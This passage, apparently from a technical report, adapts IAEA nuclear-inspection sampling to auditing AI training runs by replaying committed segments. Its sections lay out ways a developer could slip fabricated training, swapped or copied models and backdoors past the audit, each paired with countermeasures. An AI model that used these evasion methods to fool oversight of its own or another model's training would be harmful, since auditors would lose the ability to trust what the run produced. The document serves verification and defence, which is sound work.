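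The sample has to be drawn after the developer's commitment. Otherwise the developer could compute only the segments the auditor will replay and make up the rest. SciCheck therefore selects the segments with a random value that does not exist until the developer has committed, such as the fingerprint of the next block of entries on the ledger. An auditor could also choose privately, as a nuclear inspector does, but a public value lets the developer confirm that the auditor did not pick segments based on a suspicion.

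Deriving the sample from the root itself would be a mistake. A developer that had fabricated a tenth of the run could change an irrelevant detail in one of the fakes, recalculate the root and repeat until the sample contained no fakes. With 29 draws, this would take about 21 attempts on average, and each attempt would require almost no computation.

A developer could also keep submitting runs until one passed. SciCheck allows resubmission after a rejection, and the ledger keeps every attempt with its verdict. Allowing resubmission makes sense for scientists who are still looking for a method that works, but in an audit between rivals, a failed replay would have to lead to an investigation, as a defective drum does.

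Nguyen and colleagues have not yet built the ledger part of their design. In their experiments, they drew the segments when each run started. This made no difference to the attacks they tested, none of which depended on knowing the draw.

### When the developer can see that checking has ended

After each epoch in SciCheck, the developer learns which of that epoch's segments the auditor has drawn, keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest. In the experiments this reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. The saving would matter far more for a large model. With a trillion weights, and two running averages for each in the optimizer state, one checkpoint takes about 12 terabytes at four bytes per number, so a thousand take about 12 petabytes.

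Nguyen and colleagues point out that, because the total number of draws is fixed, a developer who has seen all of them knows the auditor will check nothing more and can fabricate the rest of the run without risk.

If ten draws are made at uniformly random points in a run, the last one comes on average ten-elevenths of the way through, leaving the final 9 percent unchecked. With 29 draws, the unchecked part averages about 3 percent, which in a run of 10^26 operations is more than 3 × 10^24. A developer can cheat by training honestly until the last draw has appeared and only then starting to fabricate. The usual detection formula does not apply to this strategy, which has zero chance of being caught. Because the unchecked part is at the end of the run, it also suits a developer who wants to plant a backdoor.

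The simplest remedy is to draw the sample after the developer has committed the whole run, but the developer then has to store every checkpoint until the draw. Nguyen and colleagues suggest selecting each segment independently, with the same small probability. For an average of 29 replays from 1,000 segments, that probability is 2.9 percent. The developer then can't use the draws in one epoch to predict those in later ones.

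Drawing segments separately makes the workload unpredictable, usually between about 18 and 40 replays. The chance of catching a developer that has fabricated a tenth of the run is still about 95 percent, less than one percentage point lower than with exactly 29 draws. Because this loss is so small, drawing segments separately seems clearly better than fixing their number.

### Segments from another run

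SciCheck also does not yet require the committed segments to form one continuous run that ends in the submitted model. A developer could train a harmless model, commit all its segments, pass every replay and then submit a different model. This is a form of borrowing, because the auditor examines genuine training that did not produce the submitted model.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a fix but leave it for a full implementation. The end weights of each segment must match the starting weights of the next, and the final weights must match the submitted model. For an honest developer these are identical copies with identical fingerprints, so the auditor can check every join in the run from the fingerprints alone, without allowing any tolerance. The optimizer state needs the same check. SciCheck commits it only at the start of each segment, so a dishonest developer could alter it between segments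 while the weights still matched.

The chain also needs a fixed beginning, or a developer could train on undeclared data first and present the result as the run's starting point. If the run starts from random weights, the auditor can regenerate them from the declared random seed. If it starts from an earlier model, the first checkpoint should match the end of another declared run, much as a delivery to one plant should match a shipment from another.

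Even a complete chain can contain one false link. The developer could commit 999 honest segments and claim that segment 1,000 led from there to the other model. All the fingerprints would match, and only a replay of segment 1,000 would expose the jump. If the auditor always replayed the last segment, the developer could put the jump earlier and train honestly from there on. Random replay would then probably miss the jump, just as it would probably miss a backdoor planted in one segment.

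The jump might still be easy to spot, because the weights of two separately trained models are usually far apart. An auditor could measure how far the weights moved in every segment and replay the segments with the largest movements. The measurement requires no repeated training, but the developer has to keep all the checkpoints. A developer could make each movement smaller by spreading the jump over many segments, but random replay would then be more likely to include a false segment.

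### Files that last and copies that leave no gap

Once a developer has committed a run and kept its files, the files are easier to check than nuclear material. A plant uses up its drums, but an auditor can replay the same segment five times or return to it two years later with a better method. Auditors who had been away for a year could also compare the surviving files with the recorded roots and carry on, which inspectors cannot do with Iran's uranium. SciCheck gives up part of this advantage by letting the developer delete segments nobody has drawn. An audit agreement could require the developer to keep more of them, at least for runs large enough to matter.

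Files are harder to control than nuclear material because they can be copied. If a state takes 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store, the store is 8 kilograms short, but a developer can copy a checkpoint and leave the original in place with the same fingerprint. The developer can then train the copy further elsewhere without affecting any count, root or join in the declared run.

Simultaneous inspection does not help either, because a developer can present the same training run in two data centres at once to account for the computing of both, which is impossible with a borrowed container. An auditor who compared fingerprints would notice an exact copy, but the developer could avoid this by renumbering the network's internal units in every checkpoint of one copy. The renumbered network would work the same way and pass a replay, but its checkpoints would all have different fingerprints. However,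 its starting weights would no longer match the ones its declared seed produces.

Computing time is more like plutonium than files are, because a chip training a secret copy cannot work on the declared run at the same time. The developer therefore has to account for the hours spent on the copy in some other way. To find that shortfall, an auditor needs records of what the chips were doing as well as the checkpoints they produced.

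## How the sample size is calculated

Once the operator's list is fixed, inspectors decide how many items to draw. In the IAEA's 1982 manual, the number depends on four quantities: the goal quantity M; β, the accepted risk of missing a loss of M; N, the number of items in the stratum; and x, the average amount of material in one item. N and x come from the operator's list.

### How many containers the operator must empty

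An operator who wants to remove M kilograms does best to empty as few containers as possible, since inspectors might open any of the emptied ones. If each container holds x kilograms, the smallest number is M/x. In a store with 1 kilogram of plutonium per container, the operator would have to empty eight containers to obtain one significant quantity.

Taking a little from many containers makes the theft easier to find, as long as inspectors can recognise a container that is only partly empty. Suppose they draw enough containers to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of eight empty ones. If the operator had half-emptied 16 instead, the chance of missing all 16 would be about 0.25 percent, compared with 5 percent for the eight empty ones. Inspectors therefore plan for M/x empty containers, the hardest case to detect. The calculation treats all items in a stratum as equal, but *Consequences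 of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* points out that their contents can vary with the production process.

### The chance of finding nothing

In the earlier example, ten of 100 drums are empty and an inspector opens 20. The inspector misses the first empty drum if it is among the 80 left closed, which has a probability of 80/100. In that case, 79 of the other 99 drums are also left closed, so the probability of missing the second empty drum is 79/99. By the tenth, the probability is 71/91. Multiplying the ten fractions gives a 9.5 percent chance of missing all the empty drums.

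For D empty containers among N, and a sample of n, the same reasoning gives the chance of finding none:

β = (N−n)/N × (N−n−1)/(N−1) × … × (N−n−D+1)/(N−D+1)

Statisticians call this the hypergeometric model. It applies whenever someone draws from a fixed set without putting anything back. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), for example, uses it to plan how many satellites to inspect for nuclear warheads.

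Inspectors know N, D and β and need n, but they can't rearrange this equation to get it. A computer can try one value of n after another. The manual offers a shortcut that works on a pocket calculator, which is to use the first fraction for every empty container. The chance of missing all of them is then about (1−n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β, and writing M/x for D, gives the IAEA's formula:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(x/M))

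Inspectors round the result up. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination* (Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann) applies the same relation as the first step of a plan whose later steps use more sensitive instruments.

The later fractions are all smaller than the first, so the shortcut slightly overstates the chance of missing the theft. For the 100 drums, it gives 10.7 percent instead of 9.5 percent. As a result, inspectors check a few more containers than they need to.

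### Uranium feed and plutonium powder

The manual's first example is a plant that makes low enriched uranium fuel. Its feed stratum has 12,000 containers with 20 kilograms of uranium in each. M is 1,500 kilograms of uranium, which at 5 percent enrichment would contain 75 kilograms of uranium-235, one significant quantity. To divert that much, the operator would have to empty 75 containers. With β at 5 percent, the formula gives 12,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/75)) = 469.87, so inspectors check 470 containers, about 4 percent of the stratum.

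In the second example, a plant holds 360 containers of mixed oxide powder, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides, with 0.375 kilograms of plutonium in each. M is 8 kilograms, or the contents of 21.3 containers. The formula gives 47.16, so inspectors check 48 containers, or 13 percent.

The manual also has a closer approximation. Instead of the first fraction, it uses one with a denominator halfway between the first and the last:

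n ≈ (1 − β^(x/M)) × (N − (M/x − 1)/2)

This reduces the first sample from 470 to 469, which is also the exact answer, and the second from 48 to 46.

In the second example, the exact sample size depends on whether inspectors can recognise a partly emptied container as a defect. Twenty-one containers hold only 7.875 kilograms, so the operator also has to take a third of the contents of a 22nd. Inspectors need 45 checks if they can recognise that container as a defect, which makes 22 defects to find, and 47 if they can't, which leaves 21. The IAEA's figure of 48 is enough in either case.

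Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* handles fractional numbers of defects by taking a weighted average of two exact calculations. For 21.3 defects, he would weight the calculation for 21 defects by two-thirds and the one for 22 by one-third, which gives a sample of 46. His own example is a stratum of 78 items in which inspectors want to detect defects in 3 percent of items, or 2.34 items. Putting 2.34 straight into the hypergeometric equation gives a sample of 56, but his method gives 58. In a later paper with the same title, Wendelberger (2022) warned that the approximations in use can make samples too small or too large. This mostly matters for rules that set the goal as a percentage of items. An operator who needs a whole significant quantity has to tamper with a whole number of containers, and for whole numbers the IAEA's formula never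 gives too small a sample.

In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, Krieger and Burr checked the formula for the IAEA, where both worked. In every case relevant to safeguards, it gave either the same sample size as the exact calculation or at most three items more. They recommend the exact calculation where samples are expensive.

The gap stays this small in large strata because the correction in the closer approximation never exceeds 1.5 items at 95 percent detection. Rounding accounts for the rest of the gap. Saving three items out of 48 may be worthwhile if each one requires a laboratory analysis, but saving three out of 470 hardly matters.

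The shortcut is least accurate in small strata where the operator has to empty a large share of the containers. If a theft requires emptying five containers out of ten, an inspector who opens six is certain to find an empty one, because only five are full. The shortcut still gives a 1 percent chance of missing all five empty containers. The manual advises using the closer approximation in such cases, and notes that inspectors never need to check more than N − M/x + 1 items.

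### Why one defect counts as detection

All of these figures assume a zero-acceptance rule: inspectors accept the stratum only if the sample contains no defects, and a single defect counts as detection. The manual uses this rule because it keeps the sample as small as possible. If detection required two defects, inspectors at the uranium plant would need to check about 740 containers instead of 470 for the same 95 percent chance of detection.

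After finding a defect, inspectors could check every remaining item in the stratum and correct the records, but the manual says this is generally not possible. They could also give the plant time to put its records in order and then come back. According to the manual, they will most often estimate how much the defect changes the plant's overall material balance.

The rule also requires that correctly declared items never look like defects. Avenhaus and Canty (1996), in *Attributes Sampling*, assume that a difference between the declaration and the inspector's observation is unmistakable, so the false-alarm probability is zero. This assumption separates attributes sampling from methods that allow for measurement error.

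Assuming no false alarms is reasonable when checking for an empty drum, but it may not be when replaying a training segment. The risk of at least one false alarm grows with the sample size. To keep that risk at 1 percent over 300 honest replays, the auditor would need a test that fails an honest segment only about once in 30,000 replays.

### Three items for every goal quantity

When one item holds only a small part of the goal quantity, the formula simplifies further. The term 1 − β^(x/M) is then close to (x/M) × ln(1/β), where ln is the natural logarithm, so

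n ≈ ln(1/β) × Nx/M

Nx is all the material in the stratum, and Nx/M is the number of goal quantities it contains. For a 95 percent chance of detection, ln(1/β) is 2.996, so inspectors need to sample about three items for every goal quantity in the stratum. If the operator had taken M, a sample of this size would contain three defects on average, so the chance of it containing none would be about 5 percent.

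The uranium stratum holds 240,000 kilograms, or 160 goal quantities. Multiplying the number of goal quantities by three gives 480 checks, slightly more than the 470 from the full formula. The plutonium stratum holds 135 kilograms, or 16.9 goal quantities, so the same rule gives 51 checks, compared with 48 from the full formula. Far fewer checks are needed for a lower detection probability.

| Detection probability | Items per goal quantity | Sample from the 360 plutonium containers |
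|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 3.0 | 48 |
| 90 percent | 2.3 | 37 |
| 50 percent | 0.69 | 12 |
| 20 percent | 0.22 | 4 |

The rule fails when single items are large. If every container held 8 kilograms of plutonium, the rule would require three checks per container, whereas the formula would require checking 95 percent of the containers.

Within the rule's range, the size of the containers hardly affects the number of checks. If the plant kept its 135 kilograms of plutonium in 3,600 small containers instead of 360, inspectors would need to check 51 containers rather than 48, and would measure only about a tenth as much plutonium. But doubling the stock doubles the number of goal quantities and roughly doubles the sample.

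If the goal is set as a share of the items instead of a fixed amount, the sample stops growing with the stock. The US Department of Energy sets its goals this way for its own inventories. In its most sensitive category, the sample must give 95 percent confidence that fewer than 3 percent of the items are defective. In Wendelberger's tables for Los Alamos, this takes 63 checks among 100 items and 99 among 15,000, and the number stays at 99 up to ten million items. For a goal of 10 percent defects, it levels off at 29, the same number Nguyen and colleagues calculated for training segments.

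### Segments of equal compute

Suppose a developer divides a training run into 10,000 segments that each took the same amount of computing, and the auditor wants a 95 percent chance of noticing if 1 percent of the run is fabricated. To fabricate that much, the developer would have to fabricate at least 100 segments. The IAEA's formula gives a sample of 296 segments to replay, and the exact number is 294.

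If the goal is 0.1 percent of the run, the developer needs to fabricate only ten segments. The formula then gives 2,589 replays and the exact calculation gives 2,588, more than a quarter of the run. If only one segment is false, the auditor has to replay 9,500 of the 10,000 to find it with the same probability.

The formula that Nguyen and colleagues use, 1−(1−s)^k, also approximates the exact result. It assumes that the auditor puts each segment back before drawing the next, which makes little difference when the sample is a small part of the run. It gives 299 replays for the 1 percent goal, but 29,956 for a single false segment, which is almost three times the number of segments in the run. An auditor looking for a few false segments should therefore use the IAEA's formula or the exact one.

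Nguyen and colleagues also tested their check on fabricated runs of three small networks. They used 45 fabricated runs for each combination of network and fabricated share, and replayed ten segments of each run. When 10 percent of a run is fabricated, their formula predicts that at most 35 percent of such runs will pass, but in the tests between 31 and 49 percent passed.

The worst result came from an image classifier whose runs had 83 segments. Of its 45 fake runs, 22 passed. In 21 of those, none of the ten draws landed on a fabricated segment. By the formula, this should happen in about 30 percent of fake runs, but it happened in 47 percent. A gap that large would arise by chance in roughly one group in a hundred, and there were nine groups, so it is weak evidence against the formula. In the other run that passed, the auditor drew a partly fabricated segment, but the test was too lenient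 to reject it.

### Choosing the length of a segment

Nuclear inspectors can't choose how material is divided into containers, but an agreement to audit a training run can set how many training steps go into each segment. This choice greatly affects how much work the audit takes. The table shows what is needed for a 95 percent chance of detecting that 1 percent of a run is fabricated.

| Segments in the run | Segments the developer must fabricate | Replays, IAEA formula | Replays, exact | Share of the run replayed |
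|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 95 | 95 | 95 percent |
| 1,000 | 10 | 259 | 258 | 26 percent |
| 10,000 | 100 | 296 | 294 | 3 percent |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 298 | 0.3 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 300 | 299 | 0.03 percent |

Dividing the run into more than 10,000 segments barely changes the number of replays, but it makes each replay shorter. With 100,000 segments instead of 10,000, the auditor repeats 0.3 percent of the run instead of 3 percent and has the same chance of catching the developer.

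Replaying long segments is inefficient because a cheating developer fabricates whole segments. If all 100 steps of a segment are fake, an auditor can detect this by replaying the first ten. It would be better to use the computing needed for the other 90 to replay ten steps from each of nine other parts of the run.

This holds only for cheating that requires fabricating a certain amount of computation. A developer can still switch to another model's weights in a single false segment, however short, and the auditor has to replay 95 percent of the run to have a 95 percent chance of finding that segment. But shorter segments might make the switch easier to notice, because the weights normally change less within each one.

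Segments also can't be shorter than one training step, the smallest piece of training that produces a new set of weights, so a run with 50,000 steps can have at most 50,000 segments.

### Storing more checkpoints

The main drawback of shorter segments is the extra storage they need. *OVIG* (2026), a design for checking AI training with replays, has an adjustable segment length, and shorter segments allow finer checks but require keeping more evidence. Neighbouring segments share a checkpoint, so 100,000 segments need 100,001 checkpoints rather than 200,000. For a model with a trillion weights, at about 12 terabytes per checkpoint, these take up 1,200 petabytes, compared with 120 petabytes for 10,000 segments. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which introduced the replay procedure, also found that storage grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

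Developers could save only some of the checkpoints. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), an auditor checks steps that have no saved starting point by recomputing from the nearest earlier checkpoint. If a run has 100,000 segments and the developer keeps every tenth checkpoint, a replay covers 5.5 segments on average, and 300 replays cover up to 1.65 percent of the run. The same number of replays would cover 0.3 percent if every checkpoint were saved, or 3 percent if the run were divided into 10,000 long segments. Keeping every tenth checkpoint takes no more storage than using the long segments.

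The recomputed steps can also reveal cheating. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) apply the hypergeometric formula to single steps of fine-tuning, in which a provider trains an existing model further on a customer's data. If five of 200 steps are false and the auditor draws ten, the chance of drawing a false one is 23 percent. In one set of their runs, with a checkpoint every five steps, the chance that a replay would at least pass through a false step was 55 percent.

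However, the developer can save fewer checkpoints only if replay is exact. The developer still commits a fingerprint for every segment, but the auditor can use fingerprints only to check whether two sets of weights are identical, not whether they are close. If honest replays differ slightly, the auditor has to compare the replayed weights with the original weights from the end of the segment, so the developer has to keep the originals.

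*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a real run that meets this requirement. The team trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights using software that gives identical results on different kinds of hardware, which made training about five times slower. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and a fingerprint at every step. They want volunteers to check individual steps until together they have covered the whole run.

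At the training speed they report, the run had roughly 86,000 steps. An auditor who sampled it with a goal of 1 percent would have three options:

- Treat each 100-step stretch as a segment and replay 254 of the 860 or so, which is 29 percent of the run.
- Draw 300 single steps and replay up to each one from the checkpoint before it, which comes to about 15,000 steps, or 18 percent.
- Replay just the 300 steps, or 0.35 percent, if the developer had saved a checkpoint at every step.

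A checkpoint of this model with its optimizer state takes about 19 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so saving one at every step would take about 1,700 terabytes instead of 17. For a model of this size, that much storage may be acceptable for an audit that otherwise needs few resources.

Computing the fingerprints also takes time. In the OPEN-1B run, it added about 6 seconds to each step, which would otherwise have taken about 22. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all of this delay by calculating the fingerprints on the training chips. Xia and colleagues found that fingerprinting each step's state added less than 1 percent to the time. They had much less data to fingerprint because they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

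### The fixed cost of each replay

Before replaying a segment, an auditor has to load the checkpoint and start the software, which takes as long for a short segment as for a long one. Xia and colleagues divide the work of an audit into starting up, restoring checkpoints, repeating steps and checking the results. For a model with 7 billion weights, restoring a checkpoint took 0.1 seconds and repeating one step took about 3.5 seconds. When restoring is this much faster than repeating a step, even one-step segments are efficient.

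Their full audit took more computation. They trained the 7-billion-weight model for 100 steps, saved a checkpoint every five, and planted three violations. The auditor drew ten steps at random and stopped at the eighth of these, which had a false record. By then the audit had repeated 34 steps and taken 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. Some replays overlapped, and some had to start further back because the auditor also checked how the error had changed since the previous step. This overhead is bound to be large relative to a run of only 100 steps.

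For a very large model, loading checkpoints could take most of the time. Suppose the original run lasted 100 days and the auditor has the same number of equally fast chips. With 10,000 segments, each takes 14 minutes to repeat, and 296 replays take 71 hours. With 100,000 segments, 300 replays take 7 hours. But loading a 12-terabyte checkpoint at 10 gigabytes per second adds 20 minutes to each replay. Including loading, the totals are 170 and 107 hours, so ten times as many checkpoints save only 37 percent of the time. Using a million segments would save another 6 hours. There is little reason to shorten segments much beyond the point where repeating one takes less time than loading its checkpoint.

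Shorter segments can also let a cheating developer change the weights more if the auditor accepts small differences. The developer could shift the weights by slightly less than the tolerance at every checkpoint, and ten times as many checkpoints allow ten times as many shifts. To prevent this, the auditor has to reduce the tolerance as the segments get shorter, which is possible only if honest replays of shorter segments end closer together.

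### Drawing suspicious steps more often

These sample sizes assume that every segment is equally likely to be selected. Xia and colleagues tested whether an auditor could replay fewer segments by concentrating on suspicious steps. The provider records how much the model's error and weights changed at each step. The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual these changes are, takes about 80 percent of the sample from the most unusual 15 percent of steps, and takes the rest from the remaining steps.

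They compared this with giving every step an equal chance of being drawn, using 100-step training runs of a smaller model and aiming for a 90 percent chance of drawing at least one false step. When the provider had quadrupled the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, at five steps, the auditor needed 12 draws instead of 37, and the complete audit took 49 percent less time. With ten such steps, the auditor needed 6 draws instead of 20, and the audit took 67 percent less time. But when the provider had skipped five weight updates, none of those five steps was among the most unusual. The auditor then needed 46 draws instead of 37, and the audit took 38 percent longer.

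Xia and colleagues knew which steps were false when they calculated these numbers, but a real auditor would not. The provider also writes the records and could make false steps look ordinary. An auditor can still use the ranking safely by drawing the full random sample first and then adding the suspicious steps to it. The 95 percent chance then holds even if the ranking is useless.

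## Unequal items and cheating spread over several strata

At the uranium fuel plant in the earlier example, a sample of 470 feed containers gives inspectors a 95 percent chance of detecting that the operator has taken 1,500 kilograms from the feed. If the operator takes only 600 kilograms from the feed and the rest from other parts of the plant, the chance of finding an empty feed container falls to 70 percent, and the chance of finding a defect is lower still in strata that lose less. Splitting the removals this way doesn't help the operator if inspectors plan the sample for each stratum as though all 1,500 kilograms might be missing from it. A short proof in the IAEA's 1982 manual shows that their chance of finding at least one defect somewhere in the plant then stays at 95 percent or slightly above.

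### Why dividing the theft gains nothing

Suppose stratum k has containers of x_k kilograms each. Under the single-stratum formula, inspectors leave a share β^(x_k/M) of these containers unopened. An operator who takes M_k kilograms from the stratum has to empty M_k/x_k containers, and each one escapes with roughly that probability. The chance that all of them escape is

β_k = (β^(x_k/M))^(M_k/x_k) = β^(M_k/M)

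The size of the containers cancels out, so only the share of the goal quantity taken from the stratum matters. Inspectors draw each stratum's sample independently. The chance of escaping in every stratum is therefore the product of the separate chances, and the exponents add up:

β^(M_1/M) × β^(M_2/M) × … = β^((M_1 + M_2 + …)/M) = β

An operator who takes half of M from each of two strata has a 22 percent chance of escaping detection in each stratum, but only a 5 percent chance of escaping in both.

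The manual illustrates this with the whole fuel plant, which has seven strata, and three ways of taking 1,500 kilograms of uranium from it.

| Stratum | Containers | Kilograms in each | Sample | Taken, plan 1 | Taken, plan 2 | Taken, plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 20 | 470 | 600 | 400 | 760 |
| 2 | 47,760 | 5 | 475 | 600 | 1,000 | 220 |
| 3 | 2,770 | 0.4332 | 3 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
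| 4 | 1,800 | 4 | 15 | 80 | 0 | 280 |
| 5 | 800 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 6 | 1,800 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 7 | 800 | 5 | 8 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Chance of escape | | | | 0.0443 | 0.0494 | 0.0430 |

Under plan 2, the operator has a 45 percent chance of escaping detection in stratum 1, 14 percent in stratum 2 and 81 percent in stratum 6, so the chance of escaping in all three is just under 5 percent. All three plans give results below 5 percent because inspectors round every sample size up. The manual's figures for plans 1 and 3 are slightly too low because it calculates them as if the containers in strata 5 and 7 held 4 kilograms instead of the 5 listed in its own table. With 5 kilograms, the figures are 4.66 percent for plan 1 and 4.85 percent for plan 3.

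The same argument covers an operator who takes material from several plants, as long as inspectors use the same M at each one. Sanborn (1981), in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*, found that with the more exact measurements inspectors make on a few items, the chance of detection can also depend on the total amount falsified and not on how the operator distributes it.

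### The same samples from game theory

Planning every stratum against the full loss looks wasteful, since the operator needs to take M only once. The manual tests this by treating the inspection as a game. The operator divides the theft among the strata to maximize the chance of escape, and inspectors choose the sample sizes that make this maximum as small as possible, which is called the minimax solution.

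In this solution, inspectors share out their checks in proportion to the amount of material in each stratum. The total number of checks is ln β / ln(1 − M/T), where T is all the material in the plant. For the fuel plant, T is 502,400 kilograms and the total is 1,002 checks. Inspectors would open 479 containers in stratum 1 and 477 in stratum 2, compared with 470 and 475 under the ordinary formula, and the same numbers as before in the other five. (The manual prints 15 for strata 5 and 7, but its formula gives 8.)

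The two methods agree because both make every stolen kilogram equally risky. If inspectors moved some checks from stratum 1 to stratum 2, the operator would steal only from stratum 1.

This is also why the cost of a check has almost no effect on how inspectors should divide their effort. When the manual allows costs to differ between strata, they drop out of the approximate solution. If inspectors saved money by checking fewer containers in an expensive stratum, the operator could steal from that stratum with less risk of detection. Inspectors who can't afford the full plan would do better to accept a lower detection probability in every stratum.

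### Where dividing the theft does help

The proof assumes that inspectors recognise every tampered container they open. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) covers the case where instruments are imprecise and items come in whole numbers. Its example uses invented but realistic figures for an enrichment plant with cylinders of depleted, natural and enriched uranium. One significant quantity is 20,000 kilograms of depleted uranium, 10,000 kilograms of natural uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in the enriched material. An operator can also make up one significant quantity from fractions of these amounts.

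The samples in this example were small, and an operator who took everything from one stratum had at least a 13.2 percent chance of being detected. Dividing the theft between strata lowered this to 11.2 percent. An enriched cylinder holds 60 kilograms of uranium-235, so taking the full significant quantity of 75 kilograms from that stratum means tampering with two cylinders. The operator's chance of detection was lower if he took 59.8 kilograms from a single cylinder and the remaining fifth of a significant quantity as depleted uranium. In a second example, with four strata of plutonium, dividing the theft reduced the detection probability from 90.8 to 84.6 percent.

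Inspectors have to use a computer to find the operator's best way of dividing the theft among strata, because the detection probability jumps whenever the theft requires another container. Bevill and colleagues tried all 810,000 combinations for the enrichment plant in 15 seconds. Combining the strata two at a time, and discarding every combination that was worse than another, gave the same answer in less than 0.3 seconds. They suggest that the IAEA could use such calculations to move checks between strata or to set sample sizes for the facility as a whole. Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Analysis Of Convergence And Error Propagation In Stochastic Model*, also rate a facility by the division that is hardest to detect, but they estimate each stratum's detection probability by simulating thousands of inspections.

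### Containers that do not hold the same amount

The sample-size formula uses the average content of a container, but an operator who wants to empty as few containers as possible will choose the fullest ones. In *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (1989), Jaech and Donoho of the IAEA examined strata whose items cluster around a few typical weights, then strata whose weights vary more generally. They adjusted the sample sizes to counter a specific diversion strategy.

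A later IAEA study, *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans*, treats the content of each item as random and assumes the operator empties as few items as possible. The number of items the operator must empty is then also random, and so is the sample size inspectors need. The study measures the effect on inspections by the expected sample size and the expected detection probability.

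The loss can be small or severe, depending on how much the fullest containers hold. In the earlier stratum, 360 containers hold 135 kilograms of plutonium, and inspectors draw 48 of them to detect whether 8 kilograms are missing. The table keeps the total at 135 kilograms and changes only how the plutonium is distributed among the containers.

| Contents of the 360 containers | Containers the operator must empty | Detection probability with 48 random checks | Checks needed if planned for the fullest containers | Checks needed with separate strata |
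|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.375 kg | 22 | 96 percent | 48 | 48 |
| 180 with 0.25 kg, 180 with 0.5 kg | 16 | 90 percent | 62 | 17 + 31 = 48 |
| 356 with 0.357 kg, 4 with 2 kg | 4 | 44 percent | 190 | 45 + 3 = 48 |

In the last row, four large containers cut the detection probability by more than half, although the other 356 are almost unchanged. Inspectors could restore the original probability by planning as if every container were as full as the fullest, but they would then have to check 190 containers instead of 48. If they put the four large containers in a separate stratum, they can restore it with 48 checks, by checking three of the large containers and 45 of the others. Bevill and colleagues note that inspectors ideally keep large and small items in separate strata for sampling.

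When items vary too much in content to sort into a few groups, inspectors can treat each item as its own stratum. They select an item of content x with probability 1 − β^(x/M), independently of the others. By the same proof, if a set of items holds M in total, inspectors select none of them with probability β, however unequal the items are. For the last row of the table, inspectors would check each large container with a probability of 53 percent and each small one with a probability of 12.5 percent, or about 47 checks on average.

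### Three strata in a training run

AI developers usually train a language model in several phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. A middle phase often uses a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to tasks, a program or another model scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

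Suppose a training run takes 11,000 units of computing, and the auditor wants a 95 percent chance of detecting fabrication if 1 percent of the run, or 110 units, is fabricated. If the run takes 10^26 operations, 1 percent is 10^24. The three phases have segments of different sizes.

| Phase | Segments | Units in each | Replays | Units replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8,000 | 1 | 215 | 215 |
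| Middle phase | 2,000 | 0.5 | 28 | 14 |
| Reinforcement learning | 500 | 4 | 52 | 208 |
| Total | 10,500 | | 295 | 437 |

A developer that fabricated 40 units of pretraining, 10 of the middle phase and 60 of reinforcement learning would have only a 4.9 percent chance of escaping detection.

If the auditor ignored the phases and used the average segment size, the formula would give 296 replays from the whole run. A developer could then fabricate 28 reinforcement-learning segments and nothing else, and the chance of detection would drop to 55 percent because the auditor would check far too few of the large segments. Separate strata require almost the same number of replays but take more computing, 437 units instead of about 310, because the auditor replays more of the large segments.

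Nearly half of that computing goes into the 52 replays of reinforcement learning. If the developer saved checkpoints four times as often in that phase, there would be 2,000 segments of 1 unit each. The auditor would need two more replays, but all 54 would take 54 units instead of 208. The total would fall to 283 units, or 2.6 percent of the run.

Segments of reinforcement learning are also likely to take very different amounts of computing, even with the same number of steps, because the model may write short answers early in training and much longer ones later. The auditor can estimate each segment's computing from the length of its recorded responses and select the segment with the probability required for that amount, which is 10 percent for 4 units and 28 percent for 12.

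### Generating the same responses again

These calculations assume that an auditor can replay a segment of reinforcement learning. Pretraining data exist before training starts, so the developer can hand them over, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training data during training, with each token chosen partly at random. If a replay produces one different token, the rest of that response can differ too. The model then trains on different text, and its weights diverge from those of the original run even if the developer didn't cheat.

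Fixing the random seed does not solve this by itself. Software for running language models processes many requests together in a batch and chooses the fastest way to add up the numbers. A different batch can mean a different order of addition, which slightly changes the rounding. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested SGLang, a widely used program of this kind, on 1,319 school mathematics problems. SGLang's answers to 33 of them changed when the only difference was how busy the system was.

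An auditor can avoid the problem by reconstructing the original batches. *ScaleRLT* (2026) tests this on looped transformers, language models that pass their data through the same layers repeatedly. The replay recalculated the probabilities the model had given to the tokens it chose, and it matched the original exactly in all 167 test settings, including some with batches that shrank as responses finished. But the match required the same batch, schedule of steps and low-level routines. A response that had originally shared a batch never matched exactly when replayed by itself. For this kind of replay, the developer therefore has to record which responses the system processed together and how.

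The other solution is to make each response independent of its batch. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published routines that do this in September 2025. The routines gave identical outputs in 1,000 repetitions on a model with 8 billion weights, but processed about 61.5 percent less text in the same time. The company then extended the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning with an open-source project called slime.

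The slowdown has since become much smaller. Xin and colleagues keep many of the fast routines and fix only the few settings that would otherwise change with the batch. They reproduced responses from reinforcement learning bit for bit in different batches, with models of up to 70 billion weights. Generating the responses took 3 percent longer than with standard software, and a complete training step took up to 18 percent longer. The reproducible modes already built into two common programs took between 1.6 and 10 times as long per token as the standard settings.

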